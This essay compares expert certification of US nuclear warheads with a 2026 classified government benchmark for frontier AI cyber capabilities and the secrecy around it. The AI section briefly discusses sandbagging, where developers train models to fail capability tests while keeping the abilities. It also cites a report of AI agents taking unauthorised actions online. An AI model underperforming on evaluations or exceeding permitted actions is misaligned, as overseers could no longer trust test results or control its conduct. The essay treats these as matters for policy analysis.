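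The sponsor has more power over what the public may read. The NNSA released JASON's 2005 report on QMU in full only after the Federation of American Scientists filed a freedom-of-information request, according to the federation's *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties*. JASON finished a review of the agency's long-term warhead plan in January 2015, but Tabirian (2016), in *Report Finds Commonality Issues in NNSA's 3+2 Warhead Program*, reports that the NNSA did not publish the summary until about sixteen months later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *JASON Critiques the 3+2 Nuclear Stockpile Plan* describes that summary as "deeply skeptical" of the plan. Even honest reviewers may have little influence on a debate if their report appears after Congress has voted. When Congress orders such a study, it could set a date for publishing the unclassified summary and let JASON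 release it directly.

In spring 2019, the Defense Department ended the contract through which it had long supported JASON. Jim Cooper, the congressman who had questioned the Academies' peer-review study, revealed this at a House hearing. The NNSA then gave JASON a contract to keep it working, and the letter urging faster pit production followed that November. A group with several sponsors can more easily risk offending one of them, so JASON's heavier dependence on the NNSA gave outsiders less reason to be confident that it would criticise the agency. The timing does not show that the NNSA influenced the letter, which also criticised the laboratories for neglecting ageing research.

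### Dissent over the W76

The dispute over the W76, a submarine warhead designed at Los Alamos, was about whether official assurances that it worked might be wrong. In 2005 the New York Times reported that several weapon scientists, including retired physicist Richard Morse, thought a basic weakness in the design might make it explode with much less force than intended. Officials at Los Alamos and the NNSA insisted that the warhead was sound.

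The critics had inside knowledge from working on weapons, but the law prevented them from publishing the calculations behind their concern. The laboratory had the test data and a strong reason to defend its own product, but it could not publish a full rebuttal either. Outsiders knew that two separate teams had reviewed the whole warhead in 1996 and 1997, but they could not find out whether those teams had examined this weakness or what they had concluded.

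Readers in 1987 were better off because they could compare public reports by Kidder and Miller on the same 14 cases. In 2005, a cleared panel could have heard both sides and reported publicly whether the critics had seen all the relevant data, whether earlier reviewers had considered their objection, and whether any panel member still shared it. Without that information, most outsiders could only decide whom to believe by comparing the critics' credentials with the laboratory's.

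### From stewardship to new warheads

The laboratory directors again made the case for new warheads in essays for *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a volume Brad Roberts edited at Livermore. This time they cited China's growing arsenal, Russian threats, and a weapons complex they consider too slow, rather than growing doubts about the old warheads. Kim Budil of Livermore called stewardship "exceptionally effective". Thom Mason of Los Alamos wrote that a life extension programme takes 10 to 12 years, about twice as long as comparable work took during the Cold War.

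JASON cannot test this argument as it tested the earlier one, because whether the United States needs different weapons to deter China is mainly a military and political question. The laboratories would still benefit if the answer were yes, and the directors who are urging the country to build new warheads faster would be responsible for certifying them.

Budil wrote that models checked against experiments and old tests allow confident predictions "even for configurations that have never been physically tested". Miller is stricter, and would rely on calculation only for changes that stay well grounded in the test record. The two views are compatible if a new warhead closely resembles devices that worked, but they diverge as the design becomes less like them.

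Suppose an old warhead has a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 15, a ratio of 2. After years of replaced parts, the uncertainty rises to 20 and the ratio falls to 1.5. A new design has a margin of 60. If its uncertainty is also 20, its ratio is 3, making it clearly the better choice. If its uncertainty is 50, its ratio is only 1.2. To choose between them, a laboratory would have to establish the new design's uncertainty, which is the number designers have the least data to estimate. JASON reached a similar conclusion in 2009. It found that the difficulty of certification depends on a design's details, margins and uncertainties, not simply on whether the laboratory calls the work refurbishment or replacement. It added that some replacement options would require a better understanding of boost, a fusion process in the weapon's first stage.

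The demands JASON made in 2007 would therefore apply to any new warhead. The laboratory would have to show which old tests the design resembles, and how closely. It would have to predict the results of new experiments, and find out both whether the design works and where it fails. The other design laboratory would need enough time to repeat the calculations with its own code. Even then, nobody could check for a hidden fault by exploding the warhead, the way designers did when they tested the W80 at low temperature.

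The directors also want people to accept more risk. Laura McGill of Sandia complained of a culture that puts avoiding test failures above everything else, and suggested that the military might accept a warhead that falls slightly short of some requirements in order to get it sooner, but she saw very little room for compromise on safety, security and reliability. Early failures are useful when engineers can test a part, fix it and test it again, as Sandia often can. Designers of the nuclear parts cannot do this for the whole explosion, so they might not find out that they had taken too much risk.

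Mason proposed that programmes carry out in parallel some of the steps they now complete in sequence. This would save time, but a factory could start making parts before reviewers had finished looking for faults. In 2007, JASON's doubts reached Congress before the country had built any replacement warheads, while lawmakers could still refuse to fund them. Reviewers who found a similar problem after production had begun would be asking a laboratory to stop work on a warhead it had promised to deliver quickly.

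## What ethnographers saw inside the weapons laboratories

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who reconstructed O'Leary's 1993 meeting, writes in his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study that senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos have often told him the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on the judgment of weapon scientists. Outsiders cannot inspect that judgment or the codes, but a few anthropologists and sociologists have spent time with the people who exercise it. They can describe how designers learn their trade, whom designers believe, and what worries designers express outside congressional testimony, though they cannot say whether a code is right.

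### Fieldwork behind a fence

An anthropologist usually studies a community by joining it as a beginner. She spends months or years among its members, learns their language and habits, asks what these mean to them, and writes an account called an ethnography. This method can work even in a secret institution, because much of what interests her, such as who defers to whom and how newcomers win acceptance, is not classified.

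Gusterson went to Livermore as a graduate student in 1987 and has interviewed weapon scientists there and at Los Alamos for decades since. Laura McNamara arrived at Los Alamos in 1997 to study how the laboratory talked about diversity among its staff, and stayed for six years as an observer and researcher. Her *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) describes how she went through the induction for new employees, toured the Nevada test site with a class of novice engineers, and sat in on a classified course for weapon designers. Sherry Turkle, who studies science and technology at MIT, met designers at workshops on simulation in 2003 and 2005. The MIT Press Reader published an extract from her book on the subject as *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*.

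This evidence has its own weaknesses. McNamara and Turkle give their main informants false names, so readers cannot check what a designer said or how typical he was. McNamara wrote her 2006 paper at Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories. The accounts also overlap. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his good judgment. Turkle reports the same comparison from senior scientists, but she also drew on Gusterson's interviews, so the remark may have come from just one or two people.

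### What a nuclear test did for a designer

Gusterson (1996) found in *Nuclear Rites* that Livermore used nuclear tests to judge people as much as weapons. Novices learned the work by helping to prepare a test, and the results helped decide people's rank. He describes the tests as rituals of initiation that also served a scientific purpose.

McNamara describes the same process at Los Alamos. Preparing a test took up to five years. A complicated one could cost tens of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of people, from physicists to crane operators. She is confident that no individual ever understood all of a test. Newcomers joined one group of specialists and took on more responsibility, and more risk of failure, as they learned. Several tests were always in preparation at once, so people used their skills constantly.

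According to McNamara, no single design was tested often enough for reliable statistics, so military planners trusted the designers for their long record of producing devices that worked. When testing stopped, the laboratories therefore lost a source of data and their main way of deciding whose opinion to believe. McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*, quotes a senior designer she calls Robert, who compared nuclear tests to the examinations that lawyers and doctors must pass. He dismissed the yearly certification as "a paper exercise" that did not settle who would certify the experts.

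Robert's comparison gives the tests a little too much credit, since designers passed them for decades without being able to explain the energy balance anomaly. But a designer could also fail a test, however much his colleagues admired him.

### Knowledge that is not on paper

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi went further and suggested that the ability to design nuclear weapons could disappear. They based this on "tacit knowledge", meaning skills, such as riding a bicycle, that people cannot fully write down and have to learn through practice or from someone who already has them. They summarised their research in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore were emphatic that the codes did not remove the need for human judgment. At the time, the United States had at most a few dozen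 fully experienced designers, and that number was falling fast.

Their historical evidence came from countries that tried to copy the first American bombs. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

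These delays are hard to interpret. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so a lack of design skill explains only part of the four years. The scientists who returned to Britain brought tacit knowledge with them, but the work there was still slow, either because a few people could not carry enough of that knowledge or because other problems caused much of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since used ideas from the same field of research to ask how a country could dismantle its weapons complex in a way that would be hard to reverse.

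Because the United States already has working warheads, certification depends more on judging whether changes in them are important than on being able to reinvent the bomb. In a passage of their paper that McNamara quotes, MacKenzie and Spinardi also asked whether tacit knowledge and judgment would survive among people who had never taken a design through to a full nuclear test.

McNamara saw how such knowledge could be lost. She spent a couple of hours with a retired scientist who was annotating data from a 1980s test. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he told her. At Livermore, as the designer Seymour Sack prepared to retire in 2005, his colleagues worried that his knowledge would leave with him, because his memory was so good that he had never written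 down many important things. According to Turkle, this led to an effort to videotape him and the other scientists who were about to leave.

Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left, according to a commission appointed by Congress that McNamara cites. The physicists who designed instruments for underground tests had once formed some of the laboratory's most powerful groups. By 2000 the average age in their division was 49, and most members of one group had retired within four years.

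McNamara doubts that archives and videotapes can make up for this. People preparing a particular test knew what to do with a particular memo, but a later reader lacks the work that gave the memo its purpose. Political obstacles also limited these efforts. Sandia had described a project to build a bomb guidance system as practice for its engineers, but cancelled it in 1998 after critics accused the laboratory of evading congressional limits on weapon design. The next year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a proposed electronic archive would be an irresistible target for spies, and the laboratories never built it.

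Some of the older staff at Los Alamos were preparing for a return to testing. One wanted to document the last test series of 1992 in detail, including the schedule and each person's duties. They admitted that much of the equipment they knew was already becoming obsolete. Their preparations look less eccentric now that President Trump has again talked of resuming nuclear tests. One Decision's *America Wants to Test Nuclear Weapons. How Would it Actually Work?* (2026) discussed his remarks in August.

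### Learning the lore

McNamara argues that the community of weapon scientists has survived by changing what its members do, so she does not think all this amounts to the disappearance MacKenzie and Spinardi described. One designer told her, "We are assessors." He and his colleagues now decide whether a defect in an old weapon matters, rather than inventing new ones.

The community also found new ways to train people. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year classified course called TITANS, which ends with students defending a thesis before senior designers. At Sandia, about a dozen junior engineers at a time spend a year learning how the laboratory's work fits into the rest of the weapons programme. In the TITANS lectures that McNamara attended in 1999, veterans mixed physics with stories of embarrassing failures and unexpected successes. A young physicist told her he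 was "learning the lore" of how things are and are not done.

At Livermore, some of Gusterson's interviewees found stewardship boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara rarely met this attitude among the designers she observed. This may be because the laboratories differed, but people who sign up for a two-year weapon design course are also likely to be the most enthusiastic.

Her argument is convincing about the community but less so about its skills, because an institution can attract able and committed people and still lose an ability that none of them has had a chance to practise. In 2006 she also cited the absence of open challenges to the deterrent's credibility, although the New York Times had reported the dissent over the W76 the year before. Few people outside the laboratories know enough to make such a challenge anyway.

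*Repairing Credibility* (Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, 2012) offers a useful word, "repair", for what the laboratories were doing. Trust in an institution's knowledge can break down much as a machine can, and people then have to repair it. They may bring in new instruments, reorganise the work, or describe it differently. McNamara's account contains examples of each. In October 1999 John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, told the Senate that stewardship was an unprecedented technical challenge and still a work in progress, but that "to date it is working". QMU then gave the laboratories a new way to explain their confidence. As a result, the statisticians at Los Alamos gained influence, and one of the designers from the TITANS class took a sabbatical to work with them.

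Repairs of this kind can be honest, since a laboratory that adopts a better method deserves more trust. But a new vocabulary can restore trust even when the method is no better, and an observer who studies only how people regain trust cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Code that designers cannot open

When a simulation gave a strange result, a designer whom Turkle calls Adam Luft wanted to look inside the program and test one part against another, but the newer systems at Los Alamos made this difficult. He was wary of changing anything in a weapon unless he had written the relevant code himself, because he thought scientists who do not understand their tools have no basis for trusting the results.

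One of his colleagues feared what younger designers might do. They were good at running the codes, he said, but many had modified someone else's program without understanding every part of it. All the designers of his generation had written a code from scratch.

The complaint deserves attention because a person who can read a code can find errors that a mere user would miss. But Luft himself says there are too many differential equations for anyone to check them all. Validation is harder still, and he says that in the end "proof is not an option".

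Nobody understood the whole of a nuclear test either. The laboratories managed because someone understood each part and the others knew whom to ask. The same arrangement could work for a large code, but it would fail if the last person who understood an old routine retired while others kept using it. Luft's colleague wanted to keep the "legacy" codes partly because studying them helps people understand the newer programs built on them.

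Opinions of simulation did not depend entirely on age. Los Alamos has a virtual reality chamber where designers wearing 3D goggles can stand "inside" a simulated explosion. Some younger designers disliked it. One was surprised that he learned little there beyond what he had already seen in plots on his own screen, and others felt disoriented.

At Livermore, older scientists who had been very hostile to simulation became much more positive after the laboratory started comparing weapon design to bridge building. The argument was that engineers trust their calculations and don't need to test a bridge before they build it. The comparison is weak because engineers can watch thousands of bridges carry traffic every day and examine the ones that fail, but nobody has seen an American warhead explode since 1992. More importantly, if the comparison changed people's minds, their confidence rose without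 any new evidence about the weapons.

### Can stewardship train judgment?

The managers whom Gusterson interviewed say stewardship builds and tests designers' judgment, as nuclear explosions once did. There is a good argument for this. People improve their judgment by making predictions and finding out where they went wrong, and a designer can now do this with laser shots, X-rayed implosions and subcritical experiments. A generation of Livermore scientists learned from the National Ignition Campaign that their codes could be badly mistaken.

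The sceptics reply that a designer cannot learn from any of these experiments whether he was right about a complete weapon. Simulations help even less, because a designer who practises mainly on them becomes an expert on the code. If the code models the weapon incorrectly, he may make the same mistake, and more practice will only make him more confident.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Managers are thinking of the whole programme, including the experiments, while the sceptics worry most about people who spend their careers at a computer. The answer may therefore vary by designer.

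The sceptics have a stronger case about who examines the new designers. In 1999 the seniors who judged a TITANS thesis could reject a student's argument because they had seen plausible ideas fail in Nevada. But a designer who was 30 at the time of the last test is now 64, and some of the students McNamara observed have probably become senior enough to examine others. Once every examiner has qualified by writing a TITANS thesis, passing will show that the candidate's judgment agrees with the examiners', but no nuclear test will have checked the judgment of either.

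Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that disagreements about weapons expertise match people's social interests. Those who fought hardest to preserve test expertise at Los Alamos included physicists whose status had depended on tests, while the managers who praise stewardship run laboratories that depend on its budget. Ray Kidder fits neither group, since he opposed nuclear testing but also disputed the claim that weapon scientists' judgment would keep refurbished weapons reliable.

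### Confidence and accuracy

On Gusterson's last visit to Livermore before writing his 2015 essay, designers told him they had great confidence in the stockpile because their experiments and codes were converging and because they largely agreed with one another.

The first reason is evidence about the weapons, though its strength depends on how much the designers adjusted the codes to fit. The second is evidence only if some of the designers would have disagreed had the weapons been faulty. Gusterson was struck by how quickly agreement could form at Livermore, one of the largest scientific institutions in the world. Within a decade, the laboratory went from insisting that nuclear tests were essential to saying that they were not, and its staff came to agree. New data cannot fully explain the change, because much of the change came before the laboratories had finished the machines meant to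 replace testing. Livermore's new position may still be correct, but the consensus among its staff is weak evidence for it.

Some beliefs help to make themselves true. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of a sound bank that fails because enough people think it will and withdraw their money. He adds that such beliefs have limited power over technologies, which the physical world also constrains. Nuclear deterrence also depends on belief, because a rival government that believes American warheads work will be deterred even if some of them don't. Gusterson's colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study suggested to him that this belief may be what really matters.

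But scientists' confidence in a warhead doesn't change how it would behave, which is what a laboratory needs to know when it decides whether to repair a part or ask the president for a nuclear test. Ethnographers can explain why the scientists feel confident, but finding out whether that confidence is justified requires comparing their judgments with results they did not know in advance.

The laboratories could do this with experiments they already carry out. Suppose that, before an experiment, designers predict 50 measurements by giving a range for each that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the result. If their confidence is well judged, about 45 of the ranges should contain the result. If designers who worked on nuclear tests scored 44 and younger ones who had only used simulations scored 31, the remark about drunk drivers would look justified. If both groups scored 44, it would look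 like a prejudice, at least for experiments of that kind. In either case, the younger designers might agree with one another on every prediction, so an observer who recorded only their agreement could not tell whether the remark was justified.

A laboratory could also use the archive of old tests to examine newcomers, who, unlike veteran designers, do not know all the results. It could give them the plans of an obscure test, preferably one that nobody used to adjust the current codes, and ask them to predict what happened. The early failures and anomalies would be the best choices.

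Testing Luft's worry would take a different experiment. A laboratory could plant a known error in a copy of a code, give the copy to several designers as part of an ordinary problem, and see who notices. If designers who had written a code of their own found the error much more often than those who hadn't, the laboratory would have a good reason to make every new designer write one.

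## The classified United States test for frontier AI models

Weapon scientists cannot set off a warhead to find out whether they judged it correctly, whereas people who test AI models can run them as often as they like. But in June 2026 the United States government ordered a test for the most capable models and kept the test's tasks and pass mark secret, so outsiders depend on a judgment they cannot check, as they do with warheads.

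### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after a scare about hacking. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the latest models could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic delayed the release of the best known of these models, Claude Mythos, and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could start repairs before criminals had the same tool. The order sets up a government version of this arrangement.

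*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect American military networks, has the central role. Its director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

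The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a company ask whether a model still under development is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

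The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though much of the press coverage treats them as the last month before public release. It does not specify how long the partners then have exclusive access. An earlier draft envisaged 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

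The order also states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, but it could test the model after release. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so any harm to a company depends on what else the government is prepared to do.

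### From the order to the framework

Later in June, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on security before they returned (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She adds that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. OpenAI worked closely with the government before the general release on 9 July.

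In both cases the government influenced when a frontier model reached customers. But both happened before the framework was complete, and nobody has publicly attributed either to a score on the classified benchmark. Neither the government nor any developer has said that a test delayed or changed a later release.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

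The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists these six companies as taking part. The public can confirm only that they commented on a draft or attended a meeting, not that they handed over an unreleased model. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

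According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), officials also told developers on 4 August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This gap is strange because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model from its servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open one. The NSA can download and test open models without permission, but by then attackers have them too. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said on 4 August that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open models, and that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

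Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean an ordinary commercial service, a copy inside a government network, or a security test. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, and his remark does not show whether the programme had started.

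### The lawsuit

The best evidence that the test had started comes from documents the government refused to release. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It asked the court to order disclosure of the unclassified material by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Allen (2026) makes the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing, without any legislation, which companies can release their products and which customers can have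 them.

By mid-September the science office had produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, posted samples in which grey boxes cover almost everything. He learned little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is apparently the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order also created. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement made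 that month.

*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small website Bot Mutiny, is the fullest account of the refusal. It summarises the government's letter of 30 October, according to which the agencies found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and will release none of them. But outsiders learned more from the index that came with the letter, which describes each record, than they had from the 132 pages.

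The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that list trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So officials apparently treated at least one model as covered, and approved partners for it, five weeks before they finished the rules. The first message was sent two weeks before the general release of GPT-5.6. That timing would fit the model's restricted rollout, though the index does not identify any model.

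The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers' existing customers have the best chance of early access. The order also promises help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but few of these are likely to be major customers of an AI laboratory. De Mooy counted about 100 approved organisations in August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

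The only record the government offered on legal authority is a draft of an executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged.

Its grounds for withholding the framework are harder to follow. The letter cites the exemption for classified information and warns of "grave damage to national security". But the order makes only the benchmark secret. In August, Axios reported, a White House official defended the silence about the framework by saying that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may quote secret material, though the letter says that no part can be released separately. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether they can be withheld. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

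### Why keep a benchmark secret?

A good reason to hide the tasks is that secrecy can make an AI test more accurate, which it never did for a weapons code. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, so a published task and its solution may end up in the training data. A high score might then mean only that the model had memorised the answers. Weapons designers had the same difficulty when they compared a code with the tests they had used to tune it. Testing a model on a task its developer has never seen is more like writing down a prediction before an experiment and then checking it against the result.

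In this test, developers may also prefer a low score. Accidental exposure to the tasks would make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a company that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail such tasks without removing the underlying ability. Secrecy only partly guards against these problems. A company that learns its score after every attempt can keep adjusting the model until it scores below the threshold, so the NSA would need new tasks for each attempt.

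The other main argument for classification is that disclosure could help attackers. A realistic benchmark may include software flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. This is a strong reason to hide tasks and detailed results. It hardly applies to the procedure, because knowing how long a review lasts does not help anyone exploit those flaws.

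Semafor's *View*, a commentary on the framework, adds that the government gains a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also argues that officials have little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If the science is that immature, the testers are likely to make basic mistakes, and outside criticism would be especially useful now.

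On 2 December, in a matter separate from the classified benchmark, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies concluded that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The omission is reasonable, because naming a weak system before its users had replaced it could have helped criminals. But the agencies reached their conclusion together with the companies involved, and it would have been more credible if an independent cryptographer with access to the details had agreed.

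### What could be public

De Mooy finds a precedent in export controls. For decades, the government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, so that companies could see whether the rules applied to them, but has kept its methods of assessment secret. She suggests combining a public threshold for AI, so that developers know when to expect a review, with a secret test. Several laws and bills already set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model, for instance 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. She admits that this measure is crude, because developers can add dangerous abilities after training with very little computing.

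Separating the parts of the programme shows how little of it needs protection:

| Part | What publication would give away |
|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Enough to train a model to pass or fail |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Direct help to attackers |
| Exact threshold | Some help to a developer who wants to stay just below it |
| Kinds of ability that trigger a review | Very little |
| Time limits, possible outcomes, right of appeal | Nothing useful to an attacker |
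| Number of models reviewed and labelled | Little, though small numbers might identify a company |
| How often the test is wrong | Nothing about any particular task |

The last row matters because an outsider who knew the number of tasks could judge how much to trust a narrow result without seeing any of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 50 equally difficult tasks and a model must solve at least 30, or 60 per cent, to get the label. A model that would solve 55 per cent of such tasks in the long run should not get the label, but by luck it would about 29 times in 100. With 200 tasks and the same 60 per cent threshold, this would happen only about 9 times in 100.

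Apart from luck, the testers might underestimate a model because they don't discover within 30 days how to get the best performance out of it. To measure such errors, the NSA could run its benchmark on models already on sale, whose hacking ability other researchers have measured, and publish how often its results disagree with theirs. Governments can release figures of this kind. On the day of the White House meeting, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

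### Who marks the test?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. An examining body would normally separate these jobs. Nobody outside has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. The order spreads responsibility slightly more widely than the paper suggests, since three agencies build the benchmark and the director has to consult others, but all of them belong to the same administration.

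The NSA is independent in that it did not build the models and does not depend on the developers for money, whereas Los Alamos certifies warheads that it designed. But the NSA wants to use the models. Defense One (2026) cites New York Times reports that the agency is already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told a conference in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). He may be right, but an agency that gets early access to the models it labels has a reason to set the threshold low. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models.

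Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. She names four candidates: a security centre at MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres would assess the models and the agencies would keep the final decision, an arrangement similar to the one the government already uses to approve cloud computing services. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

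She accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, since an extra assessor would have to share the same 30 days. Security is also a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive details of models, once concentrated in federal systems, may attract attackers, and each additional centre would give them another target.

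The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. Liu sees an advantage in their existing work with the agencies in charge of the benchmark, but assessors may hesitate to contradict the people who renew their contracts. The weapons programme has long faced this problem, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are federally funded research and development centres. It partly addressed the problem by making rival laboratories check one another. The government could do the same by asking two centres to write separate sets of tasks and comparing their results.

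The NSA could in principle learn a great deal about a model, since it can run the model itself. The order leaves the terms of access to the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers get a version without the usual safeguards, or any information about how the developer trained it. Almost nobody can check the NSA's own work, and developers receive assessments only when officials think it appropriate. The public also lost a source of comparison in June, when officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

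Mistakes in this test would be far easier to discover than mistakes by a weapons laboratory, because once a company releases a model, thousands of people try to misuse it and researchers measure what it can do. If the NSA had judged a model harmless and criminals then used it to break into hospitals, the mistake would be obvious to anyone who knew the verdict. The people testing a model do not know the NSA's verdict, however, whereas the verdict on warheads is public but nobody may carry out the decisive test. The NSA could correct this by publishing its decision on each model when the model goes on sale, perhaps with a short delay, which would build up a record that outsiders could score.

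The order covers dissent least of all. It provides for neither a red team like the one the law requires in the annual assessment of warheads nor an appeal for a developer who thinks the NSA is wrong. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, the congressional auditor. A company can refuse to take part, but it might hesitate after the nineteen days in June.

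Congress may soon become more demanding. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, Democratic-led committees could ask the NSA in a closed hearing how many models it has labelled, how often a developer disagreed, and whether anyone changed the result.

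## Government AI institutes that test in confidence and publish in part

One American and one British government institute were testing unreleased AI models before the NSA did, under voluntary agreements with the developers, and both have published some of their results. Outsiders can therefore read real scores, along with the number of attempts and the test's known weaknesses, which they cannot do for a warhead. But someone decides which results to publish, and in 2026 the American institute lost much of its freedom to publish.

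### What a developer hands over

The Biden administration created the American institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists among its duties making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that might threaten national security, such as hacking.

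MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The agreements let the government test models before and after public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

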